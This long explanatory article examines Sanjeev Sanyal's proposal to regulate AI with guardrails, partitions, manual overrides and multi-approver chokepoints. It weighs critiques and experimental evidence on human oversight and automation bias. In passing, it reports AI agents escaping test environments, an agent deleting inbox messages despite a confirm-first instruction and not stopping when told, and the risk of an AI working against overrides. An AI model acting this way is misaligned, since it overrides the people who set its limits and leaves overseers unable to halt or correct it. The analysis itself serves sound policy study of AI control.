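# Sanjeev Sanyal's proposals for guardrails, partitions and manual overrides in AI regulation

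## Sanyal's case for controls that do not depend on predicting AI

Sanjeev Sanyal is an Indian economist who wants governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) roughly as they regulate stock markets, with limits, barriers and stopping points that work even when nobody can predict what an AI system will do. He sits on the Economic Advisory Council to the Prime Minister (EAC-PM), which gives advice but does not make rules. Jha (2026), in *PM reviews economic roadmap*, listed him in June 2026 as one of the council's three full-time members.

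*A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper of January 2024 (EAC-PM/WP/26/2024), is the fullest statement of the proposal. Sanyal wrote it with Pranav Sharma, a science-diplomacy consultant at the Indian National Science Academy, and Chirag Dudani, an assistant consultant at the council. It puts forward five principles: guardrails and partitions, manual overrides and authorisation chokepoints, transparency, clear accountability, and a specialist regulator. The first two resemble engineering controls. A guardrail is a limit set in advance on what an AI system may do or which domains it may enter, and a partition is a barrier meant to stop a failure in one system from spreading to others. A manual override lets a person halt or redirect a system while it runs. An authorisation chokepoint blocks a high-risk action until several credentialed people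 approve it.

None of this is Indian policy. According to a disclaimer on the paper's second page, the authors are solely responsible for its contents, and neither the council nor the government endorses its facts, figures or opinions. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, counted the paper as one of several competing views inside the Indian state when the IT ministry favoured a "light touch approach". In October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said AI must be regulated and announced a consultation paper that would put safety first, according to Business Today's *‘Time has come’: Ashwini Vaishnaw says AI must be regulated* (2026).

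### From unpredictability to fixed controls

A complex adaptive system consists of many interacting parts that adjust to one another, so nobody can predict its overall behaviour from the parts alone. Ant colonies, brains and cities are standard examples. Sanyal and colleagues class AI as one too, using face recognition as their example. A separate program, called a neural architecture search algorithm, may choose billions of adjustments to a face-recognition model. If the search program develops in an unexpected direction, the face-recognition model comes out very different, though nobody meant to change it. With enough such dependencies, they argue, a small change at the start can have an enormous effect later, which they compare to the butterfly effect in chaos theory.

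If that is right, taking an AI system apart and studying the pieces will not reliably predict what it will do. But a regulator who sorts systems into risk levels before any harm occurs needs such a prediction, since calling a system "low risk" is a claim about how it will behave. The label can also go out of date without anyone noticing, because a harmless system may become dangerous when its users, setting or abilities change. The authors conclude that regulators should focus on controls that do not depend on predicting behaviour. Their model is the firebreak, a strip of cleared forest that stops a fire wherever it began. They want partitions around every AI system "regardless of the perceived risk", and describe themselves as "agnostic to risk assessment".

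Sanyal and his co-authors use "non-deterministic" and "unpredictable" interchangeably, but a system can be deterministic and still unpredictable. The equations of chaos theory are fully deterministic, yet their results are impossible to forecast for long. This mistake doesn't weaken the case, which needs only the weaker claim that regulators cannot forecast AI well enough to classify it.

### The approaches Sanyal rejects

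The paper's survey of other countries' rules describes them as they stood in late 2023. The United States then relied largely on voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, which Sanyal and colleagues objected that nobody could enforce. They saw President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as a move towards oversight, but still "advisory rather than mandatory". This understates the order's force. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, class its reporting requirements as binding, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Britain had issued principles without legal force and left existing regulators to apply them sector by sector. Sanyal and colleagues thought the principles vague and the regulators underpowered, and called the approach "largely antithetical" to guardrails.

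Sanyal and his co-authors mainly criticise the European Union's AI Act, on which negotiators had reached political agreement in December 2023. The Act sorts AI uses into four tiers of risk. It bans uses that carry "unacceptable" risk, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, including critical infrastructure, healthcare and law enforcement, carry heavy obligations such as human oversight. Limited-risk and minimal-risk systems face few obligations, mostly about transparency. Besides their general complaint about forecasting, Sanyal and his co-authors point out that Europe's own institutions disagreed about which systems belonged in which tier. The European Parliament wanted to ban more systems than the Council did, and they disagreed most about biometric surveillance.

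China requires developers to register their algorithms with the state and submit security self-assessments. The authors object that officials run this system behind closed doors, without the feedback that would expose a mistake early. They cite Covid-19 as evidence, and this is the weakest part of the paper. They refer to the pandemic's "likely lab-leak origin" in one place and a "potential lab leak scenario" in another. The origin of the virus is disputed, and one of their own footnotes leads to a *Science* article about studies that point to an animal market in Wuhan. Even a proven leak would be evidence about laboratory safety, not algorithm registries, and the rest of the argument does not depend on it.

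### The same argument, 2023 to 2026

Sanyal and Dudani (2023) made the case before the paper appeared, in *How Best To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a Hindustan Times column published on 7 November. They wrote that approaches built on advance impact analysis and risk assessment were "unlikely to work", and proposed borrowing partitions and control points from the regulation of markets.

Sanyal compared AI with the stock market, which the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) regulates, on a podcast that Business Today's *‘SEBI for AI’: Sanjeev Sanyal proposes new regulatory architecture* (2025) reported on 28 July 2025. Nobody has to know where a share price is going to regulate the stock market, he said, "So why assume we can predict AI's trajectory?" He also recalled the previous year's outages, when one update to a cloud service brought airports and cash machines to a standstill,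 and asked listeners to imagine the same thing happening with a system that no human fully understood. Outlook Business' *Need Sebi-Like Regulatory Model For Artificial Intelligence* reports that he called at a technology event for a regulator that follows how AI develops "instead of wasting time predicting where it will go".

On 20 February 2026 Sanyal made the argument in a less receptive setting, a session on risk-based policy at the AI summit in Delhi. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *Secure Finance Risk-Based AI Policy for the Banking Sector* (2026). Ajay Kumar Chaudhary, the keynote speaker, had just said that the intensity of governance should depend on risk, and had asked for a clear classification by systemic impact. Sanyal replied that AI does not fit "into any real risk bucket", because "something totally innocuous might go and blow up the whole system".

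Sanyal's evidence was social media, whose promoters had expected twenty years earlier that opinions would converge once everybody could talk to everybody. Instead, the algorithms sorted people into echo chambers. He predicted that Europe's rules would either stifle AI or, if loosened for the sake of progress, fail to control it. He was less critical of the American model than he had been in 2024, because the threat of a billion-dollar penalty at least gives companies something to lose, though the penalty comes after the damage. He said that whatever India designs should be "agnostic to how this whole thing works going forward".

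At a conference in New Delhi in June 2026, Sanyal again called AI a "non-deterministic complex system", the news agency ANI reported in *India's AI Strategy* (2026). This time he put accountability first and added that the world would eventually need a global AI body like the International Monetary Fund or the SWIFT payments network.

### One model or the whole network

Although the claim has been repeated, it is still unclear exactly what is supposed to be complex and adaptive. The paper sometimes applies the description to a single algorithm and sometimes to AI as a whole, and the evidence for the two is different.

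A single trained model does not fit the description of an adaptive system well. The parts of an adaptive system keep adjusting to one another, whereas a typical model's parameters stay fixed after training until someone retrains it. The face-recognition example describes how a model is trained, but a tester can then run the finished model on thousands of photographs and count the errors. Sanyal and colleagues themselves cite an MIT study that found higher error rates for darker-skinned women in face-recognition systems, the kind of problem an assessment before release can catch.

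A model that does not change can still be hard to predict. Kolt and colleagues, two legal scholars and a mathematician, distinguish what is regular in AI training from what is not. The standard measure of training error falls along a power law as developers add computing power, data and model size, which means that each doubling cuts the error by about the same proportion. The practical abilities that come with lower error do not follow such a regular pattern. GPT-3, built much like its predecessors but larger, turned out to be able to pick up new tasks from a handful of examples. OpenAI's o3 solved over 25% of a set of mathematics problems on which earlier models had managed 2%, and which the mathematician Terence Tao had expected to be too hard for AI for several years. Finished models can also behave unexpectedly. Those that write insecure computer code also tend to give malicious advice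 on unrelated subjects. These findings support Sanyal's doubts about forecasting, but they do not show that a model is an adaptive system.

The description suits the wider network of models, companies and users much better. Kolt and colleagues give the example of algorithms that estimate house prices. The estimates influence what buyers pay, and those prices are then used in the next estimates. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, also attributes the complexity to the combination of algorithms, institutions, markets and rules. The lawyer Rahul Matthan, who is thanked in the acknowledgements of Sanyal's paper, disagrees with much of it, but in *CAS Regulations for AI* he welcomes the idea as a way of thinking about "the entire AI landscape". Sanyal's best example also involves this wider network. The update that stopped the airports was ordinary software that did not learn or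 adapt, and it did its damage because so many organisations depended on it.

So the complexity argument is a good reason to control how AI systems connect, but a much weaker reason to stop assessing individual systems before release.

### Whether risk tiers come back in

Sanyal and colleagues still rely on judging risk in advance. Their guardrails are meant to keep AI out of "potentially hazardous territories", such as decisions about nuclear weapons. Their chokepoints apply to "high-risk actions", and their overrides belong above all in critical infrastructure. Somebody has to decide beforehand which territories, actions and infrastructure those are. When discussing liability, they recommend "categorizing sectors and apps by risk level", three pages before they declare themselves agnostic about risk. Sanyal made a similar exception in Delhi, where he granted that nobody wants AI in charge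 of the nuclear button. Of the controls discussed here, only partitions are meant to apply whatever the risk. The overrides would apply in roughly the same areas where the EU already requires human oversight.

Complexity theory does not require regulators to abandon risk thresholds either. Kolt and colleagues start from the same premises as Sanyal and share some of his complaints. They fault the AI Act for defining systemic risk by its "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, which largely ignores the unforeseen cascades complexity theory warns about. They would keep the thresholds but let regulators act on less evidence, because when a failure can spread through connected systems, each delay multiplies the eventual damage, while the burden of early measures, such as an extra safeguard, is often only additive. A regulator might therefore tighten a safety standard based on interim results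 from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, without waiting for the final report.

That calculation depends heavily on how connected a system is, since a model in a closed setting probably poses less danger. Judging systems largely by how connected they are is still risk classification. Kolt and colleagues' account also makes the EU's scheme look less rigid than Sanyal's does. The Act itself will be hard to amend, but officials can revise key provisions through secondary legislation, technical standards and a code of practice.

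Paz argues that companies respond to risk tiers, which may be a better reason to distrust the tiers. A firm can split up or relabel a product to stay under a threshold, and the harm then moves to where regulators are not looking. Paz would still keep risk assessment as one part of a broader study of how a rule changes behaviour. The argument also raises problems for Sanyal's proposals. If companies design around risk categories, they can design around partitions and override requirements too, and deciding where to put a barrier already involves guessing the route a failure will take.

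Sanyal's best reply would be to separate what is at stake from what is likely to happen. A regulator can see that an AI system operates the gates of a dam without forecasting the system's behaviour. Anyone can check today what the system controls, and therefore how bad the worst outcome could be, even though nobody knows how probable that outcome is. On this reading, "high-risk" in the paper means "high-stakes", and the guardrails and chokepoints apply where the stakes are high. That makes the position consistent but removes much of his disagreement with the EU, whose high-risk list is also based on fields of use such as infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement.

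The remaining disagreement is about the lowest risk tiers. The EU places few requirements on the systems in those tiers, but Sanyal would put barriers around them too, because he thinks a total collapse could start in a system that nobody thought worth monitoring.

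## Can AI systems be limited and kept apart?

Putting barriers around every AI system, even those that look harmless, is worth recommending only if engineers can build them. Sanyal and colleagues devote one page to this question, and they are more specific about partitions than about guardrails.

For guardrails, Sanyal and his co-authors propose "clear, technically defined thresholds" within which each system operates, with regular reassessment as the system's performance and surroundings change. The thresholds should keep AI out of decisions about nuclear weapons and stop a system from going beyond its intended function. A specialist regulator, which they also propose, would track systems against these thresholds in real time, with automatic alerts for possible breaches. They give no example of a threshold, and how well the idea works depends a lot on the kind of system.

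Guardrails can restrict what an AI system operates much more firmly than what it influences. They work well for a system with one job. If an AI system operates the gates of a dam, engineers can set a maximum opening and speed, and a simple separate controller can block any command that exceeds them. The limit holds whatever the AI does, because the AI doesn't enforce it. A general-purpose language model is harder to limit, since it has no single intended function to exceed. A defence ministry can refuse to connect such a model to its launch systems, and an inspector can check that the two aren't connected. But an officer who asks the same model to summarise intelligence reports during a crisis has let it influence nuclear decision-making without any such connection.

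### What the partitions would separate

The paper proposes "strict separation protocols" between distinct AI systems, and between AI and both other automated systems and the Internet of Things, the household and industrial devices that connect to networks. The stated aim is to prohibit a "super-connected" AI system, one that is integrated worldwide or runs a whole chain from source to delivery. The paper's position is less clear on an "Internet of Everything", in which all these systems and devices would link up. It says on one page that the state should discourage this, but in the conclusion that "we may never allow" it.

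Sanyal and his co-authors name two existing techniques for separating AI systems, containers and virtual machines, but don't explain either. A container packages a program with the files it needs, and the operating system gives that program access only to its own files and processes. Containers on one computer usually share the core of the operating system, so a fault there can affect all of them. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software and has its own operating system. A supervising program, the hypervisor, runs several virtual machines on the same hardware, and a crash inside one normally leaves the others running. Virtual machines separate programs more thoroughly than containers do, but they use more memory and take longer to start.

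Both techniques control where a program runs and what it can reach on the computer, but they don't restrict the messages it has permission to send. A trading model inside a perfectly sealed container still has to place orders, and other firms' models will react to them. A container also can't stop house-price algorithms from affecting one another through buyers.

The paper's summary also proposes partition walls "within deep learning AI models." The body of the paper doesn't discuss this idea or offer a method, probably because there is no obvious one. A deep-learning model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts, often billions of them. The same weights normally contribute to answers on many subjects, such as medicine and finance, so an engineer who walls some of them off will usually damage unrelated abilities. Training in one area can also affect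 others, as it did in the models that learned to write insecure code and then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Some large models send each piece of text through only a few of their sub-networks, but they are designed this way to save computing power, and the sub-networks still share other layers. Developers can filter a model's inputs and outputs much more easily than they can partition the model itself.

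The authors also seem to expect some leakage between systems. In their summary, one of the occasions for a manual override is when AI systems "create pathways to cross-pollinate partitions".

### The case for firebreaks

The best argument for partitions is that, like firebreaks in a forest, they can work even when no one has predicted the failure. According to Digital Watch's transcript of the Delhi session in February 2026, Sanyal was particularly worried about repairs. He said that in a connected system whose behaviour keeps changing, a fault has already spread to another part by the time engineers fix the first.

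Partitions can limit how far a failure spreads, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each AI system that fails is linked to 6 others, and each of those then has a probability of 0.25 of failing too. One failure causes 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 further failures on average. The average number of new failures rises from 1.5 to 2.25 to about 3.4 in successive rounds, and the cascade can grow until no systems are left to fail, although about one in three such cascades dies out by chance. Now suppose partitions reduce the links from 6 to 3. Each failure then causes only 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 further failures on average, and the rounds shrink from 0.75 to 0.56 to 0.42. Counting the first failure, the expected total is 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 systems.

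Cascades die out when each failure causes, on average, fewer than one further failure. The example meets this condition with half its links still in place. Partial barriers can also be enough. If all 6 links stay but better checks on incoming data halve the probability to 0.125, the average is again 0.75. But a costly programme of barriers that lowers the average from 3 to 1.5 still leaves a cascade that can keep growing.

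The example assumes that every system has the same number of links and that each link leads to a system that is still working. In real networks, a few hubs, such as a company whose model serves thousands of businesses, have far more links than the rest, so the average is a poor guide to what happens when one of them fails. A regulator can count links, but Sanyal thinks nobody can know a number like the 0.25 in advance. That is a reason to cut more links than the arithmetic seems to require, starting with the hubs.

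Sanyal's later versions of the proposal are easier to carry out than the one in the paper. On the podcast that Business Today reported in July 2025, he suggested separating AI by sector, with firewalls between domains such as finance and infrastructure. He warned against an "Internet of AI Things", in which a single failure could disrupt transport, power and finance at once. Separating sectors requires far fewer barriers than separating every system from every other. But a failure could still spread within a sector, and the separation can't be complete, because power companies sell electricity on markets and banks need electricity.

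In Delhi he added an argument about the kind of work AI is given. He said that AI plays chess very well, but he doubted that it could plan your career. Chess is a bounded problem, with fixed rules and an undisputed result. On unbounded problems, AI tends to make up an answer when it doesn't have one. He also thought compartmentalised AI would use less energy, though he gave no figures. Bounded tasks also need fewer connections, which supports the case for partitions, though he did not spell this out. A chess program needs only the position on the board. A career planner is more useful the more access it has to someone's work history, finances and messages, so its users will keep asking for the links that a partition is supposed to cut.

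### Matthan's objection

Rahul Matthan, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, argued in a column for the newspaper Mint that the barriers come too late. He reposted the column in his newsletter *Ex Machina* on 14 February 2024, a few weeks after the paper came out.

Matthan grants in *CAS Regulations for AI* that guardrails and partitions may be a sound concept, but he calls them "virtually impossible to implement" because companies have already built much of AI in modules. Many products share the same lower layers, and developers do most of their customising in the layers above. A bank's help desk and a hospital's note-taking tool may therefore run on the same model. Matthan accepts that a country could still "air-gap" some core systems, such as weapons and power grids, by cutting them off from outside networks. He thinks it would have to build those systems from scratch and would lose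 many of the benefits of building on existing work.

A further point he makes against the paper's accountability principle also applies to partitions. Companies offer their AI through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are standard ways for one program to send requests to another, and they design these for deep integration into other products. Services such as IFTTT and Zapier let people who can't write code connect products. A regulator who wanted strict separation would have to police connections that office workers can set up quickly.

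Matthan's objection is strong against the rule as the paper states it, which requires strict separation for every system. It is weaker against partial separation, partly because two systems can share a module without a live connection. If two power companies each download the same model and run it on their own computers, with no link to the developer or to each other, a breakdown at one has no technical route to the other, although both copies have the same flaws. Neither company has to build a model from scratch. Some developers publish their models' weights, so air-gapping is less burdensome than Matthan suggests, but the companies must carry every update across the gap themselves and will run older software in the meantime.

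The cascade arithmetic also supports partial separation, since containing a cascade doesn't require cutting every link. A regulator could apply a light rule to all AI systems, such as banning connections their tasks don't need, and keep strict isolation for power grids, payment systems and the like. That would be sensible, but the regulator would have to rank systems by how much harm their failure would do, which universal partitions were supposed to make unnecessary.

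### Integration by 2026

Matthan had become more pessimistic by March 2025. *Use Assembly Theory to regulate evolving technologies* (Matthan, 2025) described modern technologies as "radically interoperable" and so inseparably integrated that abstract principles, his preferred way of regulating, might not be enough.

The evidence from 2026 mostly supports him. Chaudhary, the keynote speaker in Delhi, said that AI was being integrated with payment systems, credit platforms and cybersecurity that already operate at national scale in India. He also gave a reason to keep it there, which is that AI can cut some kinds of fraud losses in high-value payments by up to 25 to 30% by spotting anomalies within milliseconds. A partition that slowed these checks or hid some of the payment data from them would reduce that benefit.

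Chaudhary said that one firm controls more than 90% of advanced chips, three firms dominate cloud computing, and a handful control the foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build their products. These figures measure dependence on a few companies. They don't measure how many live links there are between AI systems, which one would need to know to judge the risk of a cascade.

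AI agents, programs that pursue a goal by operating other software, make separation harder still, because an agent that can't reach other systems is not much use. In 2026 AI agents left the test environments meant to hold them, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The company reported this in October of that year in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. A test environment is about the easiest partition to maintain, since no customer depends on its connections. If leading developers can't rely on that one, regulators should expect less from a container around an agent that needs the internet to do its job. A power station can still cut the connection altogether, as can a laboratory that accepts less realistic tests, but a company whose agents book flights can't.

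### The outage of July 2024

Sanyal's favourite example of a cascade, the update that stopped airports and cash machines, involved a different kind of failure. In Delhi he blamed "one very small code of a Microsoft program", but he evidently meant the outage of 19 July 2024, which began with another company's software. Forno explains in *Massive IT outage spotlights major vulnerabilities in the global information ecosystem* that the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty automatic update to its Falcon product, which crashed computers running Microsoft's Windows. Microsoft had updated its Azure cloud service at about the same time, which made matters worse and may be why people remember the episode as a cloud failure.

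Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was disproportionate because so many of those machines did important work. Kolkman and York (2024) reported in *Global Tech Outage Demonstrates Need for Resiliency in Software Systems*, written for the Internet Society on the day of the outage, that hospitals cancelled operations, payment systems failed and government services stopped. Recovery was slow because technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, and some organisations had thousands of them in different places.

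The networks kept working throughout, as Kolkman and York point out. Computers at an airport did not crash those at a bank; each machine failed separately because each had received the same file from the same supplier. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. A firewall between the airport and the bank would not have prevented it, and neither would virtual machines if they all ran Windows and Falcon. Cascades did follow, since a hospital can't treat patients normally when the systems it relies on are down. Partitions or backups might have limited those cascades, but they would not have stopped the first and largest wave of crashes.

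Partitions could even add to the danger. Organisations had installed Falcon to catch intruders early, and it needed trusted access to their machines to do so. If India required a barrier around every AI system, most companies would presumably buy theirs from a few specialist vendors, and a bad update from one vendor could take down systems that had nothing else in common.

The same problem arises with shared AI models. Suppose ten banks each use a different model to approve loans, and each model has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given month, independently of the others. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a month, and the chance that all ten fail together is 0.01 to the tenth power, which is practically zero. If all ten banks use the same model and any flaw affects them all at once, the expected number of failures is still 0.1 a month, but the chance that all ten fail together rises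 to 1%. A supervisor who inspects the banks one at a time will see no difference between the two cases, and separating the banks from one another does not reduce the chance that they all fail together.

The usual remedy for common-mode failure is variety. Computers running Linux or Mac OS were unaffected by the outage, and Kolkman and York conclude that critical services need a range of products so that one fault can't bring them all down. Slower updates would help too. Forno notes that large organisations typically test an update before installing it on staff computers, but may skip this for routine products such as security tools. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to a small group of machines first and waited, most of its customers would probably never have noticed the fault. But a computer that waits for its security updates is open to attack in the meantime, and variety is expensive, since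 a bank with two models has to test and maintain both.

Neither remedy is among the paper's five principles. Chaudhary came closer in Delhi, where he called for diversified supply chains and listed concentration among the risks deserving particular attention. The paper does propose a national registry of algorithms, mainly for compliance and innovation. If the registry also recorded which model each critical service runs on, the regulator could at least see how many services would fail if one model failed.

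## Can people step in when an AI system goes wrong?

Barriers between AI systems will sometimes fail, so Sanyal and colleagues also want people to be able to stop a system that is going wrong. They would also require human approval before a system takes its most dangerous actions. The paper covers this in about a page.

### How the overrides and chokepoints would work

Under Sanyal's proposals, engineers would first find the points in an AI system's processing where a person can intervene most effectively, then build manual overrides there. They could also embed prohibitions on extreme outcomes in the algorithm itself. Several people would have to approve high-stakes actions at an authorisation chokepoint. Human decision-makers, specially trained in how these systems behave and in their own role, would review the AI's decisions in several tiers.

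Sanyal and his co-authors call the chokepoint "multi-factor authentication", which is misleading. The term normally means that one person proves their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a code sent to a phone. That keeps impostors out, but somebody still has to look at the action itself to judge whether it is a good idea.

Sanyal and his co-authors also ask for redundancy among the approvers, to avoid a single point of failure. Suppose two named engineers must both approve an action, and each is unreachable 10% of the time. The action then gets stuck 19% of the time. If any two of three engineers can approve it, it gets stuck only 2.8% of the time. Both figures assume that the engineers' absences are unrelated.

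According to the paper's summary, overrides and chokepoints should work "without limiting automation of systems". An override doesn't limit automation until somebody uses it, but a chokepoint must limit it somewhat because it delays the action every time.

How well an embedded prohibition works depends on where engineers put it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Because the agent could fail to follow her instruction, a real chokepoint would have been a separate program that held every deletion until she confirmed it. People who rely on an override also assume that the AI system will not work against it, which is not guaranteed.

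### An invented example: cutting off part of a power grid

Suppose an AI system helps run a regional power grid and can propose disconnecting a district. Two control-room engineers must approve, and they need four minutes to read the proposal, check it and agree.

If the AI proposes to disconnect the district tomorrow night for repairs, the engineers have hours to review the proposal. The chokepoint does almost no harm in this case, and it may help, because one of them may know that the local hospital's backup generator is out of order. If a transmission line is overloaded and will overheat in twenty minutes, they still have time to review a proposal, provided that it arrives promptly and both engineers are at their desks.

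But if a large power station suddenly fails, the grid may have only seconds to shed demand before other generators disconnect to protect themselves, so four minutes would be far too long. Power companies already use automatic relays, which cut off preselected areas when the grid's frequency falls below set levels. People still make the decision, but they make it months ahead, when they choose the areas and levels. An AI system could propose which areas the relays should cut, without acting in those few seconds itself, and the engineers could take a week to approve the list.

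The example raises two questions that Sanyal and his co-authors leave open. The first is what should happen if nobody answers a request for approval. The repairs should not go ahead without an answer, but with the overheating line, a refusal by default could cause a larger blackout than the one it prevents. The second is what runs the grid after someone halts the AI. An off switch is safe only if an older control program, or engineers who have practised recently, can take over.

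### Matthan's objection and two replies

Rahul Matthan, the lawyer who thought partitions almost impossible to build, is equally sceptical of the paper's "blind insistence on human oversight". In *CAS Regulations for AI* he argues that decisions were automated partly to avoid human bias. He adds that people have poorer senses and slower reactions than machines, and can no longer keep up with the machines they have built into their work.

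The point about bias matters more for loans and job applications than for power lines. Even in those decisions, algorithms have not reliably made outcomes fairer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen asked people to decide pretrial cases with and without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity.

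Matthan's objection about speed is harder to answer. Sanyal and colleagues can reply that they don't want a person behind every decision, since their summary places human controls at "key stages" of critical infrastructure. (The body of the paper says only that human control matters "especially" there.) But this reply selects decisions by how much is at stake, which doesn't address how little time there is to make them. Some high-stakes decisions are also among the fastest, as the example of the failing power station shows. A regulator would therefore have to consider how long each action can safely wait as well as how much harm it could do, and require live approval only where there is time for it.

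Vikram Kishore Bhattacharya, who represented a cloud provider on the Delhi panel of February 2026, said he believed in having "AI in the loop" rather than a human in the loop, according to Digital Watch's transcript. He was talking about cybersecurity, where AI would scan systems, compile reports and speed up responses so that people could make the value judgements in time.

Bhattacharya's idea has the machine do the tedious monitoring and leaves the judgement to a person, which is sensible when there are minutes to decide. It doesn't help when the decision must be made in less than a second. The person also sees the situation largely through the AI's report, and people often fail to notice when such a report is wrong.

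### Do people catch the errors?

Psychologists have long studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the bias persists with new AI tools and that its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and accountability.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which most people failed to stop a dangerous command. Claude Code is a programming agent that can ask its user to approve each command. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with it and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked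 937 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic sells the product and used these figures to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check. The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own code, so they had little to lose. The decline during a session is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes were equally low at the start. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

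Participants did better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. Some of these were fairly harmless, such as buying travel insurance for $12, so a few approvals may have been choices rather than mistakes.

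Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules beforehand, and blocked about 20 percentage points less. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Yet they did not feel reliably less in control than the others. This is a warning for regulators who plan to settle high-risk cases in advance, because people tend to put off the decision until they are busiest.

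People also catch some kinds of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. The workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no real difference. A bad proposal to cut off a district would probably resemble the errors that workers usually missed, because its numbers would look plausible and only someone who knows the grid would see the flaw. Trained engineers should do better than online workers, which is a good reason for the training that Sanyal and his co-authors recommend.

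People also wrongly reject AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, and in both groups participants rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. If an AI makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are bad, and reviewers stop 60% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones, they will stop 6 bad proposals and about 50 good ones. That is acceptable if stopping a proposal means a day's delay, but not if it means losing a transmission line.

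Most of this evidence concerns frequent, routine approvals, and chokepoints would be rarer. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The content of a prompt also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) blames both the number of prompts and their lack of information, since they show a command but not its effect on the user's files. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), reviewers who saw the consequence of an action made fewer unsafe approvals and decided faster than reviewers who saw the same evidence as a log, though the sample was too small to be sure about the approvals.

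So Sanyal and his co-authors are right to reserve chokepoints for high-risk actions, and the list should stay short. But an AI could get approval for several small switching operations, each harmless on its own, that together cut off the district. The title of the last study describes this problem. Before approving the next operation, the engineers need to see what it would do in combination with the earlier ones.

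### What an overseer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out five preconditions for effective oversight. The right information must be available, and the overseer must notice it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority, skill and willingness to act. An intervention that would work must also exist at that moment. An override fails if any of these preconditions is missing. If each holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five hold only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

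The paper's override mechanism deals mainly with the last two, by giving people a switch and the authority to use it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. They add that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI systems interact. Sanyal worries most about these connected systems. His overrides therefore depend partly on his partitions, since a person has a much better chance of supervising one AI system with a bounded task than a network of them.

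Gaube and colleagues would add slower kinds of oversight, in which developers look for trends over days or weeks and compliance officers enforce the rules. This would use the paper's review tiers better than having a senior official reread what a junior one has just approved.

### Why two approvers are not twice the protection

Requiring a second approver helps only to the extent that the second person judges independently. Suppose each approver misses a bad action 20% of the time. If they judge independently, both miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If the second approver instead copies the first one's decision half the time, both miss it 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12% of the time, which removes half the benefit of adding the second approver.

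Experiments suggest this worry is realistic. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who monitored an automated system in pairs each found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone, and the pairs did no better than one person. Pairs did do better when each member expected individual feedback. In Cymek's *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024), people searched images for rare targets, much as radiologists do. Second inspectors spent less time searching when they could see the first inspector's marks, but showed no sign of reduced effort when they could not. Pairs found more targets than single inspectors in both cases, so a second approver is still worth having.

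Approvers can also miss the same bad actions without copying each other, because some are hard for everybody to spot. In Anthropic's figures, for example, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the human testers refused only 6 of those (5%), compared with 13.6% of all the commands.

Sanyal and his co-authors ask for "consensus" among the approvers, which suggests a discussion and may encourage one approver to copy the other. It would be better to have each approver decide separately, without seeing the other's answer, and to record who approved what. Requiring both to agree would still block more good actions than relying on one approver. If each wrongly refuses 5% of good actions, the rule blocks nearly 10% of them.

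### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. They are also expected to remain aware of automation bias, which the paper's page on overrides does not mention.

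Sanyal's chokepoints go further than Article 14 in one respect, because they require several people to approve an action. Article 14 does not generally require this, but for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras, at least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The paper does not specify that its approvers must decide separately.

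None of this applies yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, the law firm Garrigues gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

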